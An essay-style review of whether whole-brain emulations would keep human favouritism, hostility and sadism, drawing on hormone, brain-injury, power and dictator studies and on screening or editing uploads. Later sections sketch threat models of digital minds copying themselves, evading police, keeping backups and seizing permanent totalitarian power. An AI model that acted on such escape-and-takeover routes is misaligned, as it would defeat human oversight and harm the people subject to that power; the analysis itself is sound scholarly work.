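Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring fidelity by giving the emulation many tests and comparing its results with the original person's. The tests would cover memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, as well as how helpful the person is. The emulation should match the original even in its impairments, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation of a cruel person has to be equally cruel, because a kinder one would fail to match the original.

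Researchers could add tests of the traits discussed here, such as Halevy's game with its peaceful and harmful pools, or the fake insect grinder. Some people try to look better than they are, and Linssen and Koene point out that good tests can detect inconsistent or exaggerated answers. But someone who hid their cruelty successfully before the scan would presumably hide it just as well afterwards, so both sets of results would match and look harmless. Tests in a quiet laboratory are also a poor guide to how someone behaves when frightened or surrounded by violent friends.

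More detailed emulations need more computing power, so companies selling them would have reasons to save money by leaving out detail, which could make copies worse in ways the tests miss. According to Linssen and Koene, software that overlooks connections between neurons could erase or distort memories, and a simulation whose time steps are too long can make neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't. They suggest that cheap emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that no biological brain has ever had. If buyers mostly checked whether an emulated grandfather still remembered their names and could do his old job, they might not notice a loss of sympathy for some time.

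### Does oxytocin make people favour insiders?

Oxytocin is the best-known chemical thought to affect group loyalty. In the three experiments of *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), Carsten De Dreu and colleagues had men sniff either oxytocin or a placebo. In one experiment, the men played Halevy's game. Those who had taken oxytocin put more money than the placebo group into the pool that only helped their own group, but no more into the pool that also hurt the other group. Overall, oxytocin made men more willing to act against rivals who threatened their group, but no more willing to attack for gain.

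*Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) reports a later experiment that varied whether an uncooperative rival would cost the player or his teammates money. Oxytocin made men less cooperative towards rivals when their own teammates stood to lose money.

The five experiments in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) measured bias in other ways, and oxytocin increased favouritism and, to a lesser extent, negative attitudes to outsiders. One experiment examined a subtle form of dehumanization, the tendency to credit insiders with more of the complex emotions, such as embarrassment, that people consider uniquely human. Sniffing oxytocin increased this tendency, according to National Geographic's *No love for outsiders*. In two others, Dutch men decided whether to sacrifice one person to save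 five. Those who had taken oxytocin sacrificed foreigners more often than fellow Dutchmen. According to Scientific American, this was because they spared more Dutchmen than the placebo group did, not because they sacrificed more foreigners.

A later review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that oxytocin makes people care more about insiders (raising α in the formula for preferences between groups) without changing how they feel about outsiders (γ). This can still lead people to harm outsiders. An upload without working oxytocin might therefore be less devoted to its own group and do less harm on the group's behalf, but care no more about outsiders.

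Other experiments found different effects. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* mentions one in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it made people cooperate more with both groups when the groups weren't competing. *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking* reports that when participants took the other person's perspective, oxytocin released by their own bodies eliminated the bias.

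The whole field also has a poor replication record. It took off in 2005, when Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a nasal spray of oxytocin made people more trusting. Ten years later, Gideon Nave, Colin Camerer and Michael McCullough reviewed the attempts to repeat the result. Six had failed, and the reviewers found no robust evidence that oxytocin affects trust. In 2020, a large replication co-authored by the original paper's senior author also found no general effect.

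*Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* examined 35 meta-analyses of studies that gave people oxytocin. The median effect was 0.14 standard deviations. Only nine of the 35 effects were statistically significant, and the other 26 were too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Leng and colleagues add that a typical dose is about as much oxytocin as the pituitary gland contains, and that much of it enters the blood, so any effect on behaviour might begin outside the brain. De Dreu's results may still be right, but these criticisms are a good reason not to rely on them until other laboratories have repeated the experiments with many more people.

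Sprays also test the wrong condition, because a flawed upload would be more likely to lack oxytocin than to have too much. Experiments on mice bred without oxytocin, or without the receptors for it, are closer to that case. Leng and colleagues write that these mice mothered their young apparently normally, although they couldn't feed them milk. But both kinds were bad at recognising other mice, and those without oxytocin spent as long investigating a young mouse they had met before as they did a stranger. Injecting a billionth of a gram of oxytocin into the brain corrected this.

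Without oxytocin, these mice, at least, were still affectionate but could not tell who was familiar. A human upload might have a similar deficit, though people recognise each other mainly by sight and voice rather than smell. The mice had also grown up without oxytocin or its receptors and may have adapted, while an upload would lose them as an adult.

### Testosterone and dopamine

The evidence that testosterone causes aggression is weak, though many people assume it does and would expect an upload without it to be gentler. In 2020 Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the existing studies and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between people's natural testosterone and their aggression. Giving people extra testosterone had no reliable effect on aggression.

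Testosterone may have more to do with status. In an experiment Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues published in 2016, 40 young men received testosterone or a placebo, then responded to offers of money from other players. Men on testosterone punished unfair offers more severely, but also gave larger rewards to generous players. Both responses could raise a man's standing. On this evidence, too little testosterone would probably not remove an upload's hatreds, but it might make the upload less eager to retaliate when insulted.

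The evidence that dopamine affects what people want is stronger. Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine in the brain. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, about 17% of those taking these drugs had a problem with gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7% of the other patients. Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

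These patients remember their lives and know who their friends are, but some want things they never wanted before. An upload with every memory intact could similarly have different desires if its dopamine system were overactive or underactive. Since revenge and a rival's defeat engage the brain's reward circuitry, pleasure in other people's pain is among the traits that could change.

### What brain injuries suggest about bad copies

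Brain injuries show which parts of a personality can fail while the rest continues. For example, Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, survived an iron rod passing through the front of his brain in 1848. His doctor reported that he became rude and unreliable, but Gage later held a job driving stagecoaches in Chile, so the change may not have been permanent.

Larger studies are more informative. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 American veterans with head wounds from Vietnam with 57 uninjured ones. Men with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps combine emotion with judgement, were more aggressive than the uninjured men and than men with damage elsewhere, though mostly in arguments rather than physical fights. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six people with damage to the same region were unusually willing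 to approve distressing acts for the greater good, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group in hiding. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel also found that such patients rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

A loss of empathy is typical of the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which destroys parts of the front and sides of the brain. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of patients at an American memory clinic for criminal behaviour. They found it in 37% of people with this form of dementia and 8% of those with Alzheimer's. Much of it was minor, such as theft, traffic offences and trespassing. People with Alzheimer's usually have worse recall, so a test that only asked an upload about its past could miss a loss of empathy, the more dangerous fault.

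Damage to the amygdala, which helps detect threats, can make people less wary of strangers. In 1998 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain judged unfamiliar faces to be more trustworthy and approachable than other people did. A copy that reproduced the amygdala badly might therefore be slower to see outsiders as dangerous, but it might still be prejudiced. In 2003 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues tested another patient with the same kind of damage and found ordinary levels of racial bias on a test of quick associations. A single patient can't settle the matter, but the result fits the idea that the brain stores some group attitudes separately from fear.

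An injury usually destroys tissue in particular places, while a bad scan might scatter small errors across the whole brain, so these patients can't show how often uploads would go wrong. But their cases make it unlikely that every fault would be harmless, or that a copy would lose its good and bad traits at the same rate. Several of the most common changes after frontal damage involve losing restraint or sympathy while anger stays intact.

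### The traits one by one

The table draws on the evidence about each trait from earlier sections and on the evidence about chemistry and injury. The third and fourth columns are inferences, because nobody has copied a person.

| Trait | What it depends on | Would a faithful copy keep it? | What could alter it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group favouritism | Wiring for the general tendency, memory for who counts as an insider, perhaps oxytocin | Yes, with the same loyalties | New groups, dependence on outsiders, faulty chemistry | Strong that it is widespread and fairly stable in adults; weak on oxytocin |
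| Out-group hostility | Memories of particular groups, how easily the person feels threatened, and the situation | Yes for grudges and readiness; behaviour would vary with circumstances | Safety or new threats, the example of others, loss of restraint | Good that threat provokes it; moderate that much of it is learned |
| Dehumanizing beliefs | Mostly memory, plus a general capacity to overlook others' humanity | Yes, as they stood on the day of the scan | News about the other group, a new war, a chance to gain by harming someone | Moderate; experiments have changed such beliefs, but mostly for a short time |
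| Schadenfreude | Current rivalries and the brain's reward system | Probably | The end of a rivalry, changes in dopamine | Good that it is common; weak on how the brain produces it |
| Pleasure in punishment | Reward system, prefrontal restraint, beliefs about who deserves to suffer | Probably | Provocation, frontal damage, perhaps testosterone | Moderate, but from small brain-imaging studies |
| Sadism | A lasting disposition in some people, perhaps weak distress at others' pain, sometimes experience of violence | Probably, if the original had it | Boredom, opportunity, learning to enjoy violence | Moderate that it exists; weak on its causes |

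Dehumanizing beliefs would be the easiest of these traits to copy and probably also the easiest to change, because they are largely things a person has learned about a group. Favouritism would be harder to change in one respect, since an upload could switch its loyalty to new friends within months and still prefer insiders as strongly as before.

Sadism is the trait least certain to carry over unchanged. If it comes from a lasting lack of distress at others' pain, a faithful copy would have the same lack. If it depends more on boredom and opportunity, the copy's surroundings would matter as much as its brain. In either case, copying would not turn an ordinary person into a sadist unless the copying went wrong.

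### Would a mind without a mortal body want other things?

Some critics think that even a perfect copy would soon stop wanting what the original wanted, because human motives depend on having a body that can suffer and die. In an online discussion with Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, one critic argued that people express love because they are fragile and need care, and admire heroism because life is easily lost. The critic thought a digital mind would have less use for either and would care more about things like moving to a different body. The critic added that an exact copy of someone's brain would develop different values from the original if the copy were kept on a steady drip of cocaine.

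Byrnes replied that people who have been paralysed in all four limbs since birth are perfectly capable of love. He thought that such a person would still love if a perfect emulation with similar inputs and outputs replaced their brain, and that a perfect emulation of his own brain would share his values. He also thought the example of cocaine supports the idea that the mind comes from the brain, because the drug changes how the brain works. A car engine would produce a very different torque at the bottom of the ocean, but that doesn't show that torque comes from something else.

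Byrnes has the better argument about how an upload would start out. Natural selection favoured love partly because it helped children survive, yet couples who have decided never to have children still fall in love, so the feeling can persist without the need that produced it. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise note that people with spinal injuries keep their identity despite losing much of their contact with their bodies.

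But Byrnes's example keeps everything around the brain the same, which would not be true of real uploads. Linssen and Koene accept that emulation is possible but expect an upload's personality, needs, desires and goals to shift after it leaves its biological body. They suggest testing it immediately after the upload, so that researchers can separate copying errors from later changes. The neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper goes further in the McGovern Institute's article, saying, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." The cocaine example also shows why chemistry matters, since an upload with badly set neuromodulators would resemble a permanently drugged person.

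It is harder to say which traits would drift. One theory holds that fear of death makes people cling to their own group. In 1994 Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had just written about their own death more strongly preferred a pro-American writer to a critical one. If the theory is right, uploads with backup copies might become less partisan. But a replication by about 20 laboratories, published in 2022, found little or no effect, so there is little reason to expect this.

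Other motives would depend even less on mortality. The woman's hatred of the soldiers who killed her father doesn't come from expecting to die, and a sadist's pleasure depends on the victim's pain rather than on the sadist's own body. An upload would no longer need to fear infectious disease, one of the dangers that Buchanan and Powell think make people hostile to outsiders. But it might have new things to fear. Linssen and Koene imagine criminals infecting the computers that run an upload and torturing it until somebody pays a ransom.

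## What would power and life as software do to these traits?

A librarian who distrusts foreigners can do them little harm. A faithful emulation of that librarian would start with the same distrust, but it might soon live among a million copies of itself, think a thousand times faster than any foreigner, or run the police. Nobody has lived in these conditions, so the evidence comes from people in partly similar positions, such as twins, managers and dictators.

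### A group made from one person

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts a world in which emulations are cheap to copy and compete for work in lightly regulated markets. He calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Members would trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and would share finances, legal liability and politics. He expects the common clans to discriminate against rarer ones. Favouritism within clans would be a worse problem than family nepotism today, and emulations would need strong rules to suppress it.

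Twins offer some support for this. In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported that identical twins cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma than fraternal twins did. Copies would be even more alike, since they would share every memory up to the moment of copying. But being alike doesn't make people loyal. Two copies of a selfish man would both want the best job, and each would mind if the other got it. Hanson expects clans to stop their members competing or arguing with each other, and thinks members would bond better if they seldom met. Most emulations would work in teams drawn from several clans and identify mainly with those colleagues, which might reduce rivalry between clans.

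*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a more extreme group, whose members are willing to die for its aims. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and keen, run a copy for an hour's work, delete the copy, and start the next job from the saved version. This could multiply output several times over, but only if the workers accept deletion, as some people might. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Someone who believes this could regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening.

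In Choi and Bowles's model, altruists died out without war because selfish members of their own group exploited them. A group of identical altruists has no selfish members, so its loyalty could last without war. But such a group might be alarmingly willing to fight. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find this horrifying, but a superorganism of identical copies could replace its dead with new copies and might accept the losses.

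Extreme loyalty could also lead people to hurt outsiders they don't hate. In the earlier example of helping an insider at an outsider's expense, someone who cares half as much about insiders as about themselves refuses if γ, the weight they put on outsiders, is above 0.3. If they value a fellow copy as much as themselves, they refuse only if γ is above 0.8. A fairly kind person could therefore harm outsiders to help a million copies of themselves, even if they would never do so to help their neighbours.

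### Humans, animals and other software as outsiders

How an emulation and outsiders treated each other would depend partly on whether each took the other's feelings seriously. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (feeling) and agency (planning). People credited the dog with a good deal of experience but little agency, and the robot with some agency but almost no experience. If biological humans saw uploads as robots, they would believe uploads could plot without being able to suffer, which would give them reason to fear uploads and little reason to be kind to them.

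In 2005, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues ran a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. The robot trembled, screamed and begged participants to stop the electric shocks. All 20 participants went up to the highest voltage, compared with 65% in Milgram's best-known version, where participants believed they were shocking a man. The robot was a crude toy, however, and an upload that talked about its childhood would be much harder to dismiss. In a survey of 300 Americans that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and those who used it more were more inclined to think so.

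Self-interest can have the opposite effect. Brock Bastian and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who expected to eat beef or lamb soon attributed less of a mind to cows and sheep than people who expected to eat fruit. This resembles the experiment in which imagining hurting a stranger for $10 made the stranger seem less human. Emulations wouldn't need meat, but an emulation that profited from deleting thousands of short-lived workers might find it convenient to think that the workers didn't mind being deleted.

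Biological humans could also seem mindless to emulations because they are so slow. Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people attribute more of a mind to animals, robots and cartoons that move at about human speed than to slower or faster ones. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a human who paused for one second would keep it waiting for what felt like nearly 17 minutes. He predicts that emulations would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Humans could no longer earn wages, but they might live off investments as retired people do, and workers rarely rob or kill retired people. That comparison is a little too comforting, since most workers have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, while later generations of emulations might know no humans at all.

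Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, worry that digital minds could become an abused lower caste because they are machines. They suggest a principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Uploads would have an interest in this principle, but it would give less protection to a pig, whose abilities and experiences differ from theirs.

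### Does power make people crueller?

The most famous evidence that power makes people cruel is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners. He stopped it after six days because some of the guards had become abusive. But in 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported, based on the experiment's archives, that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh. In a similar study by Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, which the BBC broadcast in 2002, the guards were uncomfortable with their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

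The guards may also have been unusual people. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland advertised for volunteers for a psychological study, and mentioned prison life in only some of the advertisements. The advertisements that mentioned it attracted people who were more aggressive and narcissistic and less empathetic than those who answered the others. If high office attracts similar people, cruelty among the powerful may not be an effect of power.

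Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly assigned 162 business students to be leaders and let them divide real money between themselves and their followers. A leader could take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some could also take 150 points at a cost of 180.

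| Leader's position | Estimated chance of taking extra money at followers' expense |
|---|---|
| One follower, smaller sum only | 39% |
| Three followers, smaller sum only | 61% |
| One follower, larger sum available | 59% |
| Three followers, larger sum available | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but temptation could explain part of the increase. The larger sum was three times as attractive, and when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20 instead of 60. In a second experiment, the leaders first learned that only about 3% of participants thought a responsible leader would take the extra money. People who scored high on honesty took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them once they gained power. This is evidence that power changes people as well as revealing what they were like. But both experiments measured greed,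 and nobody could gain anything from the followers' unhappiness.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, combined 813 samples totalling 269,534 participants and found that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less inhibition. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it seems to strengthen whatever tendencies people already have, including helpfulness and aggression. This is plausible, but an average link between power and boldness can't show that power makes kind people kinder and cruel people crueller.

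*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on whether giving people a temporary sense of power makes them more or less helpful. Overall it did neither. When other people could see what participants did, those who felt powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than those who didn't. When nobody could see, they were 0.37 less helpful, though the margin of error just includes zero. Only 23 of the results distinguished public from private behaviour, so these figures are rough. But they fit the experiments on spite, in which more people destroyed a stranger's money if the victim couldn't tell who had done it. A ruler who controlled all the records could act in private whenever they wanted.

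Many of the older experiments are less reliable. Researchers often asked participants to remember a time when they had power, and others have questioned whether the results replicate. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* found that the effects shrink or even reverse when people struggle to remember such a time. *Power and Revenge* reports that a brief experience of power made habitually powerless people more vengeful and habitually powerful people less so. That would be a reason to worry about uploads of people who had little power, but some of these experiments tried to make participants feel powerful by having them strike a pose. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested powerful poses on 200 people in 2015, the poses made participants feel more powerful but did not make them take more risks.

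Outside the laboratory, Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues distinguished power over other people from control over one's own life in *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (2018). Among 793 Poles, those who felt they had more power over others reported more verbal aggression (a correlation of 0.18). After accounting for this, the researchers found that people who felt more in control of their own lives reported less. The two feelings also had opposite links with aggression and exploitation among 557 employees at different levels of seniority. These are self-reports, so they can't establish what caused what. Still, an upload that no longer had to fear illness or old age would gain control over its own life, which seems to be the harmless part of power.

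Only a few experiments have come close to measuring cruelty. In one, published in 2012 by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky, participants decided what a partner had to do to qualify for a prize draw. Those who had power but a role that others looked down on chose the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. Uploads might be in that position if they ran much of the economy while many humans still regarded them as mindless software.

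### Stalin, Mao and Hitler

Experiments can't test the effects of absolute power over a country, so Althaus and Baumann look at Stalin, Mao and Hitler, who they think had strong dark traits, including sadism. They cite reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered their loved ones to watch, and that Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire. He had the executions filmed and supposedly watched the film repeatedly.

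Some of these reports are less reliable than others. The story about Hitler watching the film comes from Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who spent decades polishing his own reputation. Much of the evidence about Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider one-sided. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that, with hindsight, historians and journalists look harder for signs of cruelty in rulers who caused disasters, and may overlook the same signs in rulers who did some good.

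They also accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than the personalities of individual rulers have. Political collapse helps ruthless people, since a politician who won't betray or murder anyone is at a disadvantage when rivals will. Power may then have made these men worse. And many of the deaths did not require a taste for cruelty. Most of the people who died because of Mao's policies starved in the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

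Althaus and Baumann reply that personality still matters among leaders who share an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. But their circumstances also differed from his. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to remove him in 1964, whereas by the late 1930s Stalin had killed most of the people who might have tried to remove him.

Unexpected deaths of leaders provide a cleaner test, because their timing has little to do with conditions in the country. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after those of democratic leaders. The study measured growth, not cruelty, but it is good evidence that an individual's qualities matter more when institutions don't constrain them.

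### What holds people back

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, argues that uploads would be dangerous because they have human values. Stalin's desires were human, but they were for himself. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but they put themselves and those they love first, which is why societies need locks and police. In Dearnaley's view, the law can keep people civilized because they all have ordinary human abilities. A burglar, for example, can't outthink an entire police force or be in 50 houses at once.

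A criminal upload might be able to think faster than the detectives pursuing it, copy itself, keep backups in case it was caught, and perhaps improve its own intelligence. Dearnaley imagines someone who has raised their IQ to 1,000 and is still at the mercy of a person with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. Virtual luxury wouldn't stop such a tyrant from seeking power, because dictators also want admiration and obedience, and those who have made many enemies can't safely retire. Most uploads would suffer along with the biological humans. Dearnaley concludes that uploading is safe only if a trustworthy AI, much more intelligent than any upload, enforces the law.

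Denmark's experience under occupation supports the idea that many people behave well because they expect to get caught if they don't. In September 1944 the Germans arrested the Danish police, and for the rest of the war only an improvised watch corps patrolled the streets. The criminologist Johannes Andenaes reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement hardly increased, presumably because victims of these crimes usually know who committed them. War and shortages may have contributed to the rise in robberies, but they should have encouraged fraud as well.

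Even so, the great majority of Danes robbed nobody. Dearnaley remarks that police solve very few crimes less serious than murder, which suggests that conscience, habit and reputation restrain most people more than the law does. A faithful upload would keep the person's conscience and habits, so Dearnaley's argument works best for the minority restrained only by the threat of punishment, and for decent people who would grow used to getting their own way.

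It also depends on some uploads getting far ahead. If everyone could copy themselves and think faster, the police could too, and nobody would gain an advantage. One reader replied to Dearnaley that society could switch troublemakers off or copy them less often. That would work as long as the troublemakers didn't control the computers.

### Could plenty and good institutions replace the old restraints?

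Since threat is the best-supported trigger for hostility, a safe and prosperous society of uploads might be a friendly one. Groups would have little to fight over if they could all have nearly everything they wanted. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced technology to create so much wealth that, if digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, humans could find this at least 90% as good as having everything.

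Hanson forecasts that if copying is cheap, employers will copy good workers until wages fall almost to the cost of running them. Emulations would work most of the time for near-subsistence pay, although they need not feel hunger or pain. Abundance would therefore last only if somebody limited copying. Hanson thinks the emulations' poverty would make war more likely, but their age would make it less likely, because most would have the temperament of people over 50.

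Conquest might also be more profitable than it is now. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's economy, while an attacker who deletes a digital population can put its own copies to work on the same machines. In Choi and Bowles's model, hostile groups benefited in a similar way, because the winners' children filled the losers' land. Upheavals could also come quickly, since at a thousand times human speed a century of politics would take about five weeks.

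On the other hand, uploads could build institutions that humans can't. A police officer could copy themselves to search private files. The copy would report any crime it found and then stop running, so nothing else would leak. Two hostile states could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and regularly reset them to a saved state, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. Courts could consult an archived copy of a defendant to find out what the defendant had intended.

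But whoever controls such tools could use them just as well for oppression. Shulman writes that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted person, enough for one official per resident, and replace them with fresh copies before their opinions changed. Such a workforce could protect a liberal constitution indefinitely, or "create an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several parties to supervise any digital security force jointly. Uploads would have to agree to this before any one of them became strong enough to refuse.

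### A cruel ruler who never dies

So far, death has limited how long any tyrant can rule. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Many tyrants also lose power to their own associates. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders' coups removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. An uploaded dictator with backups would not die of old age, and guards copied from the dictator's most loyal follower might never plot a coup. Althaus and Baumann warn that if such a person controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic tendencies.

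The victims could be software as well. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds inside one computer without anyone outside knowing. Today a torturer's victims may escape or die, and torturing thousands of people takes many accomplices. A torturer could copy a software victim thousands of times. At a thousand times human speed, a victim would live through 11 months in one night, and the torturer could then restore the victim from a backup and start again.

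A trait that only a few people in a hundred have could matter more than one that everybody shares. Suppose that 100 people were equally likely to gain permanent control of the world, and that one of them would create ten billion victims. A 1% chance of that outcome means 100 million expected victims. These figures are invented, and the outcome requires one person to win complete control, keep it and want cruelty on that scale. Even if we knew the first uploads well, we couldn't be sure what later ones would be like, because market competition between emulations could change their characters for better or worse.

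Cruelty on such a scale may be more likely to come from wanting a particular group to suffer than from sadism. In experiments, sadists enjoyed hurting people only when they believed the victim had suffered, and one person can't watch ten billion victims, so a sadistic ruler might be satisfied with far fewer. Wanting particular people to suffer is also more common than sadism, and someone who believes an entire people deserves to suffer has a reason to make sure every one of them does, whether or not anyone is watching.

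## Could the worst traits be screened out or edited out?

The makers of the first uploads could choose whose brains to scan, whereas nobody chooses the personalities of the next generation of humans. The makers might also be able to alter the copies before running them.

### Testing the volunteers

Althaus and Baumann think it would be crucial to test candidates, especially the first few, for dark traits such as sadism and psychopathy, because early uploads could have so much influence over what followed. They compare this to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators read an applicant's psychiatric records and interview former spouses and neighbours. Most people would find this intolerable for an ordinary job but accept it when a bad appointment could be disastrous.

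The existing tests aren't good enough to screen candidates for uploading. Most are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever candidate can lie. A sadist only has to disagree with the statement "Hurting people is exciting", and someone hoping for digital immortality has much more reason to do so than a visitor to a personality website. Althaus and Baumann add that researchers have mostly studied people whose dark traits got them into trouble. Callous people with good self-control would be the most dangerous in power, but psychologists know the least about them because they rarely end up in prison or therapy.

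Other screening methods have weaknesses too. Friends and colleagues could describe the candidate, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, which would be hard to hide. But researchers would have to calibrate the scans on known psychopaths, so the scans might miss the kind who never get caught.

Makers could also test the uploaded copy instead of the candidate, by putting it in a simulated world where it seemed to have gained complete power over somebody helpless and watching what it did. An upload that couldn't tell the simulation from reality would find it much harder to fake kindness, but the test would mean deceiving a person who had done nothing wrong.

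### How much would a good test help?

Suppose that 2% of candidates are dangerous, roughly the prevalence of psychopathy, and that the makers upload 100 people chosen at random. The chance of including at least one dangerous person would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Now suppose they have a test that catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are dangerous, and 20 of them pass. Of the 9,800 harmless candidates, 9,310 pass. One in 467 of those who pass is therefore dangerous, and the chance that a group of 100 uploads includes at least one dangerous person falls to 19%. If candidates learn to fake the test and it catches only half of the dangerous ones, that chance is 66%.

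| Screening | Dangerous people among those who pass | Chance of at least one in 100 uploads | Chance of at least one in 1,000 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| One test that catches 50% | 1 in 94 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| One test that catches 90% | 1 in 467 | 19% | 88% |
| Two unrelated tests that each catch 90% | 1 in 4,423 | 2% | 20% |

These figures are hypothetical, since no such test exists. A second test helps this much only if it catches people the first one misses, and someone who lies successfully on one questionnaire could do the same on another. The figures also assume that candidates are no more likely to be dangerous than other people. Althaus and Baumann suspect that dark traits are more common among leaders, partly because people with these traits want power more. If 6% of candidates were dangerous, even the better single test would leave a 49%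 chance of uploading at least one dangerous person.

The better test also rejects harmless people. At a prevalence of 2%, they make up nearly three-quarters of those it rejects. Rejecting them would be a minor injustice if uploading were just a job, but a terrible one if it were the only way to avoid dying.

The makers could reduce the risk by making all their uploads from one well-tested person. The chance of that person being dangerous would be one in 467, but if the test had failed, every upload would be dangerous. A hundred different people are much more likely to include someone dangerous, but the other 99 might be able to restrain that person.

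Screening for rare traits would do nothing about ordinary favouritism. A panel that rejected every sadist would still accept a manager who favours old schoolmates when hiring, and if it rejected everyone with any preference for insiders, it might have few candidates left. It could look for unusually impartial people, since individuals differ a good deal in how strongly they favour insiders. But someone who treats Germans and Poles alike might not be impartial between their own copies and biological humans, and the panel couldn't test for this before the copies existed.

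### Digital drugs

If the makers can't find people without a trait, they might try to remove it from the copy. Bostrom suggested adjusting the motives of emulations this way. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter of his book, describes the method as giving an emulation the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs, and says real drugs can already change people's motivations to a limited extent.

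A drug travels through the blood and acts wherever there are matching receptors, including where the doctor doesn't want it to. In an emulation, an engineer could change the numbers that represent those receptors in only one brain region. Bostrom expected this to make research much easier. Engineers could also run altered and unaltered copies of the same person side by side, and go back to the saved version if the change went badly.

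But precise control helps only if engineers know what to change. Weakening an upload's whole reward system might stop a sadist from enjoying cruelty, but it would probably also spoil the enjoyment of music and friendship. Engineers would have to learn by trial and error, on people, which changes affect which pleasures. Bostrom foresaw that moral objections to such experiments could slow research on motives while uploads kept getting more intelligent, so uploads might become very powerful before anyone knew how to adjust what they wanted. Less scrupulous teams might also take the lead.

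### The case for moral enhancement

Philosophers had been arguing about similar changes to biological humans. In 2008 Thomas Douglas suggested that many people would be better without certain feelings, such as a strong aversion to a particular racial group or an impulse towards violence. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that moral enhancement by drugs or genetic methods might be necessary for human survival. They thought that people evolved to care about a small circle of relatives and neighbours at a time when one person could harm only a few others, and that sympathy has hardly widened since, although technology now allows a handful of people to kill millions. They accepted that no drug yet reliably made people more altruistic or just, but thought that researchers should look for one urgently because education alone might be too slow.

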